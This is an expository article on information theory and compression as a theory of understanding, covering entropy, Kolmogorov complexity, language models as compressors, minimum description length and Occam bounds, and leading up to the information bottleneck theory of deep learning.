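# Compression, meaning and the information bottleneck theory of deep learning

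## Bits, codes and the layers of a neural network

Compressing something means rewriting it in fewer symbols. Many researchers in computer science, statistics and neuroscience hold that compression is close to understanding, because a system that can describe its data briefly must have found the regularities in them, and finding regularities is much of what people mean by understanding. The best-known attempt to make this idea exact is the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed in 1999 with Fernando Pereira and William Bialek. Tishby later offered it as an explanation of how deep neural networks learn.

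The idea takes its units from information theory. An old difficulty with that theory is that it leaves out meaning. Shannon (1948), who founded it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wrote that messages often have meaning, but "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". For the engineer, it matters only that the sender picks one message from a set and that the equipment can handle any of them. The mathematician Warren Weaver gave an extreme case in his introduction to the theory for a wider public, collected in part as *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*. The two possible messages are the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes". A relay that is either open or closed can signal which one the sender chose, so the choice amounts to one bit, the same as a coin toss.

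Weaver left open the possibility that we can learn something about meaning from compression, even though the unit used to measure it ignores meaning. He noted that the engineering could still be relevant to meaning when meaning is irrelevant to the engineering. To judge the arguments since then, a reader needs a few quantities, all of which one small example will illustrate.

### Codes and entropy

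A weather station reports each day's weather over a wire that carries only zeros and ones. The town has four kinds of weather. A neighbour sometimes carries an umbrella.

| Weather | Share of days | Codeword | Length in bits | Neighbour carries umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | never |
| Cloud | 1/4 | 10 | 2 | half the time |
| Rain | 1/8 | 110 | 3 | always |
| Snow | 1/8 | 111 | 3 | always |

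With four possibilities, the obvious code uses two digits for each day. The code in the table uses shorter codewords for more common weather and averages ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 digits per day. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split an unbroken string into codewords without error. For example, 0110100 can only mean sun, rain, cloud, sun.

The lengths follow a rule. An outcome with probability p deserves a codeword of −log₂ p bits, which means one more bit each time the probability halves. The same number measures surprise: snow, at 3 bits, is more of an event than sun, at 1. The average over all outcomes is the entropy,

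H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where Y stands for the day's weather. Here it comes to 1.75 bits, and no code that preserves every report can have a lower average length. (When the probabilities are not neat powers of one half, a code has to bundle several days together to get close to the limit.) Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, which would give 2 bits in this town, and zero when the weather never changes.

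Knowing something about the weather saves a quarter of a bit each day. Language offers much bigger savings. Weaver put the redundancy of English at about 50 per cent, meaning that the statistics of the language fix roughly half of what anyone writes. Shannon showed what such statistics capture by generating text from them. When he drew letters with their natural frequencies, he got gibberish, but when he drew words so that each followed its predecessor about as often as in real English, he got "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". The procedure contains no account of meaning, yet each improvement in the statistics made the output look more like English and would also have shortened a code for English. Much of the case for compression as understanding comes from that observation.

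### The price of a wrong model

A code is only as good as the probabilities behind it. Suppose the station uses a code from another town, where all four kinds of weather are equally common. It now sends 2 digits a day where 1.75 would do. The excess of 0.25 bits is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, between the true probabilities p and the assumed ones q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y)/q(y)).

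KL divergence is never negative. The chapter *Information Theory* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* expresses the same fact by saying that the average code length reaches its minimum only when q equals p. KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping p and q can change its value greatly. A forecaster who expects rain on a quarter of days and thinks snow impossible has no codeword for snow, so the code length is infinite when it does snow. In the reverse case, where it never snows in a town but the station uses the table's code, the waste is just 0.25 bits a day.

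### What one thing tells about another

Now suppose that someone indoors cannot see the sky but can see the neighbour. Call the umbrella X, the thing observed, and keep Y for the weather, the thing one wants to know. The neighbour carries the umbrella on 3/8 of days. When it is there, cloud, rain and snow are equally likely, which leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. When it is absent, the day is sunny four times in five and otherwise cloudy, which leaves 0.72 bits. The weighted average of the two is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), about 1.05 bits. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty:

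I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1.75 − 1.05 = 0.70 bits.

Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing the weather reduces uncertainty about the umbrella by as much as knowing about the umbrella reduces uncertainty about the weather. It is zero only when the two variables are independent. It is also a KL divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode weather and umbrella together using a code that treats them as unrelated.

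Two properties of these quantities cause trouble later on. The first is that relabelling does not change them. If the neighbour carried the umbrella on exactly the days when they now leave it at home, it would still supply 0.70 bits to anyone who knew the habit. *A Visual Introduction to Information Theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) makes the same point with coloured marbles. If every colour in a record is swapped for a different one by a fixed rule, no information is lost, although every colour in the record is now wrong. Mutual information therefore measures what a perfect decoder could extract, not how hard the extraction would be.

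The second concerns quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature. An exact real number takes infinitely many bits to write down. We can sort the values into intervals and count those instead, but then the entropy depends on the intervals chosen. Once they are narrow, halving their width usually adds one bit.

### Throwing information away

The codes so far are lossless, so the receiver gets back exactly what the station observed. A lossy code gives up some accuracy to make messages shorter. If the station stops distinguishing rain from snow, sends 11 for both and lets the receiver write "rain", the average falls from 1.75 to 1.5 digits, and the record is wrong one day in eight. JPEG images and MP3 recordings also give up some accuracy to reduce file size.

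Rate-distortion theory, also Shannon's, gives the fewest bits that keep the average error within a set limit D. Formally, R(D) is the smallest mutual information between the original and its reconstruction among all schemes that respect the limit. For a yes/no record, *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) derives R(D) = H(p) − H(D), where p is the probability of a yes and H(·) is the entropy of a yes/no variable with the given probability. An exact diary of the umbrella takes 0.95 bits a day, while one that may be wrong on one day in eight takes only 0.41. These limits are for very long records, and short codes do worse. In the paper's smallest case, a code stores two fair coin flips in one binary digit by keeping the first flip and guessing the second. It uses half a bit per flip and gets a quarter of the flips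 wrong on average. No other two-flip code beats it, although the theoretical limit for that error rate is 0.19 bits per flip. Someone must also define in advance what counts as an error, and the right definition depends on the use. Confusing rain with snow matters a great deal to a road-gritting crew but hardly at all to a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. The information bottleneck, which looks for a summary that keeps little about X and much about Y, is partly a proposal about where that definition should come from.

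Whatever the choice, losses are permanent. Suppose that a doorman logs the neighbour's umbrella but forgets one in three. Call the log T. The weather affects the umbrella and the umbrella affects the log, but the weather has no other route into the log, so the three form a chain, Y → X → T. The data processing inequality states that

I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;X).

Later steps in a chain can preserve or lose information about its beginning, but they can never add any. The log carries 0.35 bits about the weather, half of what the umbrella carried, and no analysis of the log can recover the rest. A calendar might help, but only because it is a source outside the chain.

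### Networks as chains

An artificial neural network is a long calculation done in simple stages. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input number by a separate weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The outputs of all the units make up the layer's activity, which is the input to the next layer. A deep network has many layers. What the network computes depends on its weights, which can number from a few hundred to many billions.

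Without the curve applied to each sum, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Two curves matter here, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Tanh is S-shaped, steep around zero and flattening towards −1 on the left and +1 on the right, so sums of 3 and 30 give almost the same output. ReLU turns every negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so its output has no upper limit. Tanh's flatness at both ends, which ReLU has only for negative sums, became one of the main points in the dispute over Tishby's theory.

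A network learns from examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". The loss measures how bad its answers are. For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is again a code length. If the network gives probability q to the correct label, the loss on that example is −log₂ q. (Practitioners mostly use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) A network forecasting the weather from the umbrella alone could not get its average loss below 1.05 bits, the conditional entropy calculated above, and any excess would be a KL divergence between the true probabilities and its own. So training a classifier already means looking for a short code for the labels, given the inputs.

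The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. It starts from random weights. At each step the computer takes a small random batch of examples, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss on that batch, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Training takes thousands or millions of steps. The method is called "stochastic" because the batches are chosen at random, which makes the path of the weights jittery.

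A low loss on the training examples proves little by itself, because a network with enough weights can memorize them. Users want the network to generalize, which means performing well on data that wasn't used in training. Tishby's theory is an attempt to explain why large networks generalize as well as they do.

Information theory enters because a layer is a summary. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, describe learning as the search for a representation T of the input X that is useful for inferring the target Y. In a plain network each layer sees only the layer before it, so the data processing inequality applies all the way along:

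I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;T₁) ≥ I(Y;T₂) ≥ …

No layer of a trained network therefore holds more information about whether the photograph shows a cat than the raw pixels did. The network may put that information into a form that the last layer can use easily, a change that mutual information does not measure. It may also discard other information, such as the lighting, the background and the angle of the shot. Mutual information can measure this loss, at least in principle, and the loss is the main focus of Tishby's theory.

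### Four meanings of "compression"

By this point the word has begun to shift, and arguments in this field often start with one sense and finish with another. There are four:

- A short description of the data. This is the sense of the weather code and of a ZIP file. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, takes it to the limit.
- A short description of the model. Here the thing to shorten is the network itself, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits. *Information-Theoretic Understanding of Population Risk Improvement with Model Compression* (2019) applies rate-distortion theory in this way, with the weights as the message. A short model need not discard anything about its input: a program that copies its input unchanged is about as short as programs get.
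- Little information about the input kept in a layer, that is, a low I(X;T). A giant lookup table that turns each of a million photographs into the word "cat" or "dog" compresses strongly in this sense, although the table itself takes a great deal of space to write down.
- Tight clustering of a layer's activity. All the cat photographs might produce nearly the same activity, and all the dog photographs another. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy keep this apart from a low I(X;T), because "nearly" matters. If one cat gives 0.9990 and another 0.9991, the activity has drawn together, but a perfect decoder can still tell the two photographs apart and no information about the input has gone.

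## The claim that to understand is to compress

People who say that understanding is compression usually mean that whoever understands something can describe the data about it briefly. Their argument has three steps:

1. If data contain a regularity, a description that uses it can be shorter than a full list.
2. Anyone who has a much shorter description must therefore have found regularities.
3. Having the regularities of a subject is what it means to understand it.

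The standard example is Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws (Queloz and Beckmann 2026, *Why We Care About Understanding*). With these laws and a few numbers for each orbit, an astronomer can work out where Venus will be without consulting a book of coordinates.

### Versions of the claim

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin gave the claim its best-known wording, "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!", and traced it to Leibniz. According to Chaitin's *Epistemology as Information Theory* (2005), Leibniz noticed in the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686) that some equation passes through any finite set of points, even points scattered at random. The existence of an equation therefore doesn't show that the points follow a law, but the equation for random points is extremely complicated. In 1932 Hermann Weyl took up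 the problem and asked how anyone could measure the complexity of a law. Chaitin treats a theory as a computer program that calculates the facts, and measures its complexity by counting its bits. A program can always just print the facts, but such a program is as long as the facts and explains nothing. A theory succeeds to the extent that it is shorter than the facts it explains.

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow came to a similar idea by studying the senses. In a 1969 passage quoted in Wolff's *Intelligence Via Compression of Information* (2023), he compared compressing information to answering an intelligence test or finding the right scientific concept. He later withdrew part of this. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), he points out that about two million fibres leave the two human eyes, while the first visual area of the cortex alone has perhaps a billion neurons, so the brain's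 representation of a scene probably gets more redundant along the way. A compact code would also make learning harder. To learn, an animal has to estimate how often things happen, and in a compact code each neuron is active for many different things, so no single neuron's activity gives a clean count of any one of them. Barlow concluded that what matters is to know the redundancy in the world, whether or not the brain removes it. This view still links understanding to regularities, but it doesn't require a system that understands to store less.

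Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, considers improvement in compression the important quantity. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an artificial agent that stores everything it observes, keeps trying to compress the record and receives an internal reward for every bit it saves. Such an agent would be recognizably curious. It would lose interest in a dark room once it had nothing left to learn there, and in a screen of white noise because the noise has no pattern to learn. Schmidhuber counts an unusually large saving as a discovery. Newton's law of gravity, written as a short program, saves bits on every record of a falling apple, and Einstein's theory saves more by covering cases where Newton's predictions are inaccurate.

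Others turned the claim into a test. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the use of text compression as a benchmark for intelligence to Matthew Mahoney in 1999 and to Marcus Hutter's 2006 prize for compressing Wikipedia. Ilya Sutskever, a leading developer of large language models, applied the same reasoning to them. Queloz and Beckmann report his example of a detective story. To predict the culprit's name on the last page, a model needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives on the pages before.

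### The shortest program

Chaitin's measure is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines K(x) as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x and then stops. A string of ten thousand ones has a very low K, because a one-line loop prints it. The first ten thousand binary digits of π also have a very low K, although they look patternless. Unlike entropy, K is defined for a single string, without probabilities.

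The value does depend on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Suppose the shortest Java program for x has a certain length. Someone who prefers LISP can write a translator from Java to LISP once and put it in front of that program, so the LISP complexity exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the translator. The same holds the other way round, which gives

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

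where C depends on the two languages and not on x. For long strings the constant hardly matters. For short ones it can matter more than anything else, since nothing prevents a programmer from designing a language in which a single keystroke prints *Hamlet*.

A more serious limitation is that no program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, find the first with complexity above a million bits and print it. That program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. So a file compressor can show that a string has a description at least as short as the compressed file, but in general nobody can tell whether a much shorter one exists. On Chaitin's picture, scientists can therefore recognize a better theory when they have it but can't usually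 prove that it is the best.

### How a predictor becomes a compressor

Practical compressors use prediction instead. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, encodes a whole message in very close to the ideal −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability of the message. It needs only a predictor that gives a probability for each possible next symbol. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the message AIXI and an alphabet of three letters, A, I and X. The sender and the receiver have the same predictor, and the sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1.

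1. At the start the predictor gives A a probability of 0.45, I 0.30 and X 0.25. The sender divides the interval in those proportions. The first letter is A, so the sender keeps A's share, from 0 to 0.45.
2. After an A, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The sender divides the remaining interval again and keeps the share of the second letter, I, which runs from 0.09 to 0.36.
3. Two more rounds, for X and the last I, leave the interval from 0.322 to 0.341.
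4. The sender now has to point to a place inside that interval in as few binary digits as possible. Each digit picks the lower half (0) or the upper half (1) of what is left of the range from 0 to 1. After seven digits, 0101010, the range has shrunk to 0.3281–0.3359, which lies wholly inside the target.

The receiver runs the same predictor, sees that the number lies in A's share, writes down A, divides that share again and continues until it has all four letters. The code takes seven bits, compared with 32 in an ordinary text file. The width of the final interval equals the probability of the whole message, here about 0.019, so the ideal code length is about 5.7 bits. Ignoring rounding errors, the method never exceeds the ideal by more than two bits, however long the message. The higher the probabilities the predictor gives to the letters that actually occur, the wider the final interval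 and the shorter the code. A language model's cross-entropy loss on a text is therefore the length of the compressed text.

Conversely, a compressor can be used as a predictor. The method is to append each candidate symbol to the text, compress the result and measure how much the file grows. A symbol that adds 3 bits gets a probability of 2⁻³. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, a common file compressor, in this way to continue a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords. It produced gibberish with an occasional word in it, while Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, produced fluent sentences about life peers.

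They then compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, photographs, recorded speech and random data. The figures are compressed sizes as percentages of the original, and the last column includes the size of the compressor.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Random data | Text, with the compressor's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used in 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 | 23.0 |
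| Small network, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, but it compressed images better than PNG (58.5 per cent of the original size) and speech better than FLAC (30.3), formats designed for those purposes. The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla even lower figures, 43.4 and 16.4. The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

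The last column reverses the ranking. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the data. Of the five compressors here, the small network gives the shortest complete description of the text. Which column matters depends on the claim being tested. A theory in Chaitin's sense is a complete program, so the weights have to count, and by that measure a large language model doesn't compress one gigabyte of data at all. Delétang and colleagues estimate that such models would need terabytes of data to save more space than their weights take up. The raw figures, which leave out the weights, measure how well a model predicts once someone has it, and most of the recent evidence concerns that narrower quantity.

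### Better compressors and test scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, asked whether models that predict text better also do better on tests. They used 31 public language models, from different companies and with different designs, and three collections of text chosen to be newer than the models' training data: web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. General-purpose models compressed all three collections, while models specialized in code or mathematics compressed only the one for their own field. The researchers measured compression in bits per character, not counting the size of the model, and compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks in three areas: knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. The correlation between the average score and bits per character was −0.93 (negative because fewer bits went with higher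 scores), and a straight line predicted the scores to within about 3 points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95.

Huang and colleagues left one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen, out of the fit between compression and mathematics scores, because there were signs that its training data had included benchmark questions. Its scores were higher than its compression predicted. The correlation was also much weaker when the text didn't match the skill, as when they compared mathematics scores with the compression of general web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. There seems to be no single ability to compress that carries over to everything. And a correlation across models can't show that better compression makes models more capable, since more data and more computing power would improve both compression and capability.

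Later work has questioned how generally the linear relationship holds. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects that earlier studies treated code as a branch of natural language, although code has strict syntax and programmers define its abstractions explicitly, as functions and classes. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* lists compression among the standard tools for evaluating models and choosing training data, but uses it to find out how the amount of context a model had in training affects where it stores what it has learned about a task.

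### Noise, zip files and ciphers

Random noise is the oldest awkward case for the three-step argument. There are fewer short programs than long strings, so most strings can't have a short program. Grünwald and Vitányi state that fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten. A record of coin tosses almost certainly has a Kolmogorov complexity close to its own length, which is about the maximum for a string, yet the record means nothing. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, no compressor made random data smaller.

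Noise takes many bits to describe but has no meaning, so the number of bits in a description doesn't measure the meaning in it. This doesn't refute Chaitin, who would say that noise has no theory and so leaves nothing to understand. Extreme brevity is no better as a measure of meaning, because the most compressible file is one that repeats a single symbol.

A zip program is a harder case, because it does compress, and nobody thinks it understands the novel it has shrunk. Queloz and Beckmann reply that it detects real but shallow regularities in the text, such as repeated strings and frequent symbols. They compare it to a stenographer who copies Brahe's catalogue in shorthand, using regularities in the notation. The copy is much shorter, but it doesn't help predict where Venus will be. Kepler compressed the same records by using regularities in the motion of the planets.

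The reply preserves the link between compression and regularities but weakens the link between regularities and understanding. Anyone who produces a short description has found some structure, but that structure may belong to the way someone wrote the subject down rather than to the subject itself. This is the main question for language models, and we can't answer it from the compression rate alone. Some networks predict well without having learned the underlying law. Queloz and Beckmann therefore deny that understanding is compression and call compression the shadow of understanding. In their account, understanding consists in having a mental model of how the parts of a subject fit together. Such a model allows prediction, which in turn allows compression.

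Queloz and Beckmann also discuss a case where more compression seems to bring less understanding. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" from a single operation, written ↑ and meaning "not both", and in 1917 Jean Nicod found one formula that could replace a whole set of axioms. But "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and ordinary arguments become very hard to follow. Queloz and Beckmann answer that this is a false saving, because a smaller vocabulary makes every statement longer, and the preference for simple hypotheses has to take both vocabulary size and statement length into account. They do count the reduction as a real insight for someone who studies logic itself.

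Encryption causes a different problem. A novel of a million characters, encrypted with a short key, can be described by the compressed novel, the cipher program and the key, so the encrypted file's Kolmogorov complexity is far below its length. But the file looks like noise to anyone without the key, and if the cipher is good, no compressor that runs in a reasonable time will shorten it. The claim that regularities allow shorter descriptions is therefore true here only for someone with the key or unlimited time.

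### Separating structure from noise

One reply to the problem of noise is to stop counting all the bits together. Late in his life Kolmogorov proposed to describe a string in two parts. The first part describes a set S of strings that share some pattern, and the second says which member of the set is the one in question. The structure function gives the cost of the second part for any limit α on the length of the first:

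h(α) = min { log₂|S| : x is in S and K(S) ≤ α }.

As the limit α rises, the set can fit the string x more closely and h falls. At some point the two parts together are about as short as the shortest program for x. The smallest α at which this happens is the amount of structure in the string, also called its sophistication, and the remaining bits are noise. Grünwald and Vitányi call the structural part the "meaningful" information.

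If a bent coin is tossed 10,000 times and comes up tails exactly 1,000 times, a very short program can describe the set of all sequences with that many tails. Picking out the one that occurred takes about 4,700 more bits, so the string is nearly all noise. With a fair coin, the set is all sequences of 10,000 tosses, and the string again has almost no structure. A string of ten thousand ones also has almost no structure, but it has no noise either. Sophistication is therefore low for both random and monotonous strings, which bore Schmidhuber's agent, and it can be high only for strings whose pattern needs a long description.

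The structure function doesn't solve the problem of the encrypted novel because, like Kolmogorov complexity, it puts no limit on computing time, so the encrypted file has about as much structure as the novel itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sets a time limit. Among the probability models that run within the limit, the chosen model is the one that minimizes its own length plus the average number of bits needed to describe the data given the model. The length of that model is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), and the remaining bits are the data's time-bounded entropy.

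Entropy and epiplexity both depend on the observer. Pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short key into a long string, are a clear example. Cryptographers believe, but haven't proved, that some of these generators produce strings that no reasonably fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. For an observer without the key, such a string is all entropy and has next to no epiplexity, and the same is true of a well-encrypted novel. Photographs of animals have a good deal of epiplexity, but shuffling their pixels removes almost all of it.

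A time limit also changes what counts as a good description. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. For an observer with unlimited time, the rules are the best description, and there is nothing more to learn. An observer without time to run every step does better to learn what kinds of objects form on the grid, such as the "gliders" that travel across it, and how they behave. That model is longer than the program that produced the data, so Chaitin's rule that the smaller program is always the better theory fails for this observer. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. By Kolmogorov's measure, it learned almost nothing, because it started from rules that fit on a page.

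Researchers can estimate epiplexity, which gives it a practical advantage over sophistication. The simple method is to train a network on the data and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. This is close to adding up Schmidhuber's compression progress over training. Finzi and colleagues report that the estimates correlate with performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, and that they help explain why training on text transfers to other tasks more broadly than training on images. They add that the measure does not guarantee good performance on any particular task. It measures how much structure a model has learned, and much of that structure can be irrelevant to the task.

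## Occam's razor as a rule about description length

Finzi and colleagues choose the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to encode both the model and the data. This rule is a modern form of Occam's razor. William of Ockham, a medieval philosopher, wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". Sober (2026) quotes this line in *Ockham's Razor* and remarks that Ockham was not the first to hold such a view. Philosophers today usually state the razor as a comparison: other things being equal, prefer the simpler theory.

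A theory can be simple because it has few principles or because it assumes few kinds of thing, and the two often conflict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry points out. When astronomers assumed an unseen planet, Neptune, they added an object to their theory but could explain the irregular orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of motion. Description length measures both kinds of complexity on one scale, since a full account has to list the planet and state the laws.

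### Convenience, truth and prediction

People give three reasons for following the razor. The most modest is convenience, because short theories are easier to learn, check and use. Hardly anyone disputes this, but as Sober notes, it doesn't show that simple theories are true.

A bolder claim is that simple theories are more likely to be true. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations a higher probability before seeing any data. Karl Popper objected that the simpler theory is often the less probable one. "The orbit is a circle" can't be more probable than "the orbit is an ellipse", because every circle is an ellipse. One reply is to compare circles with ellipses that aren't circles, but logic alone doesn't settle which of those is more probable. Sober thinks there is no general answer, and that a preference for simplicity is justified only when what we already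 know about the subject supports it. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with drugs. It may be sensible to assume that an untested drug has no effect. Assuming that aspirin has no side effects is simpler than assuming it has some, but worse, because aspirin is known to act on the body in several ways.

Others claim only that simple theories predict better, whether or not they are true. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit accidental patterns in its data that won't recur. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike gave a formula that estimates how well a model will predict, using its fit to the data and its number of adjustable parameters. The evidence that simpler models predict better is mixed. According to Dubova and colleagues, there is little evidence that complex models beat simple ones at predicting whether offenders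 will reoffend, but very complex models have succeeded at predicting the shapes of proteins. The claim about prediction is the one that matters for neural networks and the one that a theorem can support.

### Bits for the model and bits for the data

The minimum description length principle, or MDL, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, turns the razor into arithmetic. The best model is the one that minimizes

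L(model) + L(data | model),

where the second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the model's help. Suppose that a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the tosses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The coin lands heads 60% of the time | 10 | 971 | 981 |
| A list of all the tosses | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

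The 10 bits specify which of the 1,001 possible numbers of heads occurred. The table leaves out the bit or two needed to name the type of model. MDL selects the biased coin because its total description is shorter. If the coin had landed heads only 510 times, stating the bias would still have taken 10 bits but would have saved less than one, so MDL would have selected the fair coin. MDL therefore doesn't always select the simplest model. It selects a more complex one if the extra bits needed to describe the model are fewer than the bits saved in describing the data.

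The same rule follows from probability theory. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a model given the data is proportional to P(model) × P(data | model). Taking −log₂ of each factor turns the product into a sum of two code lengths, so the most probable model is also the one with the shortest total description, provided that a model of L bits starts with a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. Ray Solomonoff applied this weighting to every possible computer program. His prior probability for a string x is

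M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p that print x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. MDL picks one model, while Solomonoff's method lets all the programs vote. Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, states the main result: on any sequence that a program can generate, the probability that the method gives to the correct next symbol approaches 1. Nobody can run the method, because no program can compute M.

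Bayesian statistics also penalizes flexible models, even without a prior preference for short ones. A flexible model allows many outcomes, so it has to give each one less probability on average. For the coin that landed heads 510 times, one model is that the coin is fair, and another is that it has some bias, with all biases equally likely. The second model gives much of its probability to records with very different counts, such as 200 or 900 heads, so it gives the actual record only about a twentieth of the probability that the fair-coin model does. The physicist David MacKay, quoted in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), said that Bayesian inference therefore contains the razor "automatically and quantitatively".

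This penalty applies to a theory's flexibility, not its number of parts. Dubova and colleagues mention quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, which has many components but makes extremely precise predictions.

### What a short rule guarantees

The simplest argument that a short rule that fits old examples should also work on new ones needs only a little probability. Suppose someone fixes a code for rules before seeing any data, and a learner then finds a rule of L bits that gets all n examples right. Suppose also that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the future cases.

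1. Consider a single bad rule, one that errs on more than a fraction ε of all cases. The chance that it gets n examples right by luck is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
2. There are at most 2ᴸ rules of L bits. The chance that even one of the bad ones fits all the examples is therefore at most 2ᴸ · e^(−εn).
3. Set this equal to a small number δ and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every L-bit rule that fits the n examples has

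error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

This is the Occam bound. For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 1 per cent, it comes to (693 + 4.6)/100,000, or about 0.7 per cent. The guarantee holds even if the learner searched through more rules than there are atoms in the universe.

A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has an L of 32 million, and the bound on its error is about 22,000 per cent. No rule can have an error above 100 per cent, so this bound rules nothing out. The network would need to fit 2.2 billion examples to bring the bound down to 1 per cent. It may still generalize very well, but we can't conclude that from this argument.

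Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a version that allows mistakes on the training examples and any prior P over the rules:

error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(rule)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With P = 2⁻ᴸ and the numbers from the first example, the added term is 5.9 percentage points, so tolerating mistakes makes the guarantee much looser. Wilson points out that L can be the size of the compressed file of a trained network, rather than the raw size of its weights. He cites Lotfi and colleagues, who used this approach in 2022 to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of weights misclassifies at most 16.6 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

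### Objections to the bound

A rule that is long in one language may be short in another, although, as with Kolmogorov complexity, the difference is at most the length of a translator. A 1,000-bit translator raises the bound in the example from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent, but with ten million examples the rise is only from 0.007 to 0.014 per cent. The choice of language therefore matters for small samples and hardly at all for very large ones, provided that nobody makes it after seeing the data, since they could then pick a language that describes their favourite rule in one bit.

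The no-free-lunch theorems look like a stronger objection. If a learner has seen what a lamp does for 64 of the 128 settings of seven on-off switches, there are 2⁶⁴ ways to fill in the rest. If all of them are equally likely, every method of guessing gets half the remaining settings right on average, and a preference for simple rules helps no more than a preference for complicated ones. This doesn't contradict the bound, because short rules almost never fit a large sample in such a world, so there is rarely a rule for the bound to apply to. Wilson replies that our world isn't like that, citing evidence from Goldblum and colleagues (2024) that real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity. The razor then depends on a fact about the world that no theorem can establish, much as Sober says.

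A subtler objection is that the derivation does not involve simplicity, since step 2 uses only the number of rules. Someone could pick 2^1,000 rules at random, most of them extremely complicated, and refer to each by a 1,000-bit number. If one of them fitted the 100,000 examples, its guarantee would be the same 0.7 per cent. Wilson accepts this, and says the guarantee holds for any prior, even one unrelated to how the data arose. The guarantee comes from committing in advance to a small set of rules.

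That is correct, but the lottery would almost certainly produce no rule that fits the data. With yes/no answers, the chance that any rule on the list fits 100,000 given examples is at most 2^(−99,000). Short programs do far better, since people keep finding ones that fit. Simplicity matters to the argument only as a good way of choosing the set.

### Whether large networks obey the razor

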